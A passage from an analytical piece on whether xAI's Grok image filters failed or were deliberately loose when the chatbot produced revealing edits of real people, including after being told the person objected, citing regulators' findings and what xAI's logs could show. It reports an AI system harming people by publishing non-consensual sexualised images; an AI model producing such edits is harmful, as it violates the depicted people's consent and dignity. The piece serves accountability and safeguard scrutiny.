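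Technical difficulty is a weak excuse. Revealing clothing is among the easier things for a classifier to recognize, and journalists sorted half a million of Grok's pictures with existing tools. Consent is much harder to detect, because a photo looks the same whether or not the person has agreed to the edit. But a developer can avoid that problem by refusing all edits that put real people in revealing clothing, as rival chatbots apparently did. This would needlessly stop some users from making such edits to their own photos.

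It is less clear whether the pictures that reporters obtained in late January came from a filter failure. xAI told the Canadian investigators that its limits covered the chatbot, and if so, a filter failed on most of the reporters' prompts. But Conger and colleagues reported that the limits covered only @Grok, in which case the chatbot may have done what xAI allowed. The reporters needed no clever wording to get the pictures, since they told Grok outright that the person objected.

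None of this proves that anyone weakened the filters on purpose. Musk's own bikini picture and his many posts celebrating Grok's growth show that he enjoyed the attention, and Vergnolle cites a report that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. Her interpretation is that someone removed the guardrails or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. Dufresne found that the companies had "made informed decisions" about how they built and released the tool, but not that they had intended the result.

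xAI's logs could settle much of this. If the output check scored these pictures as sexual and the system published them anyway, the cause was a rule or a threshold that someone had chosen. If the scores were low, the classifier was at fault. Ofcom has used its legal powers to collect a large amount of evidence about X, but it has not published any records of this kind.
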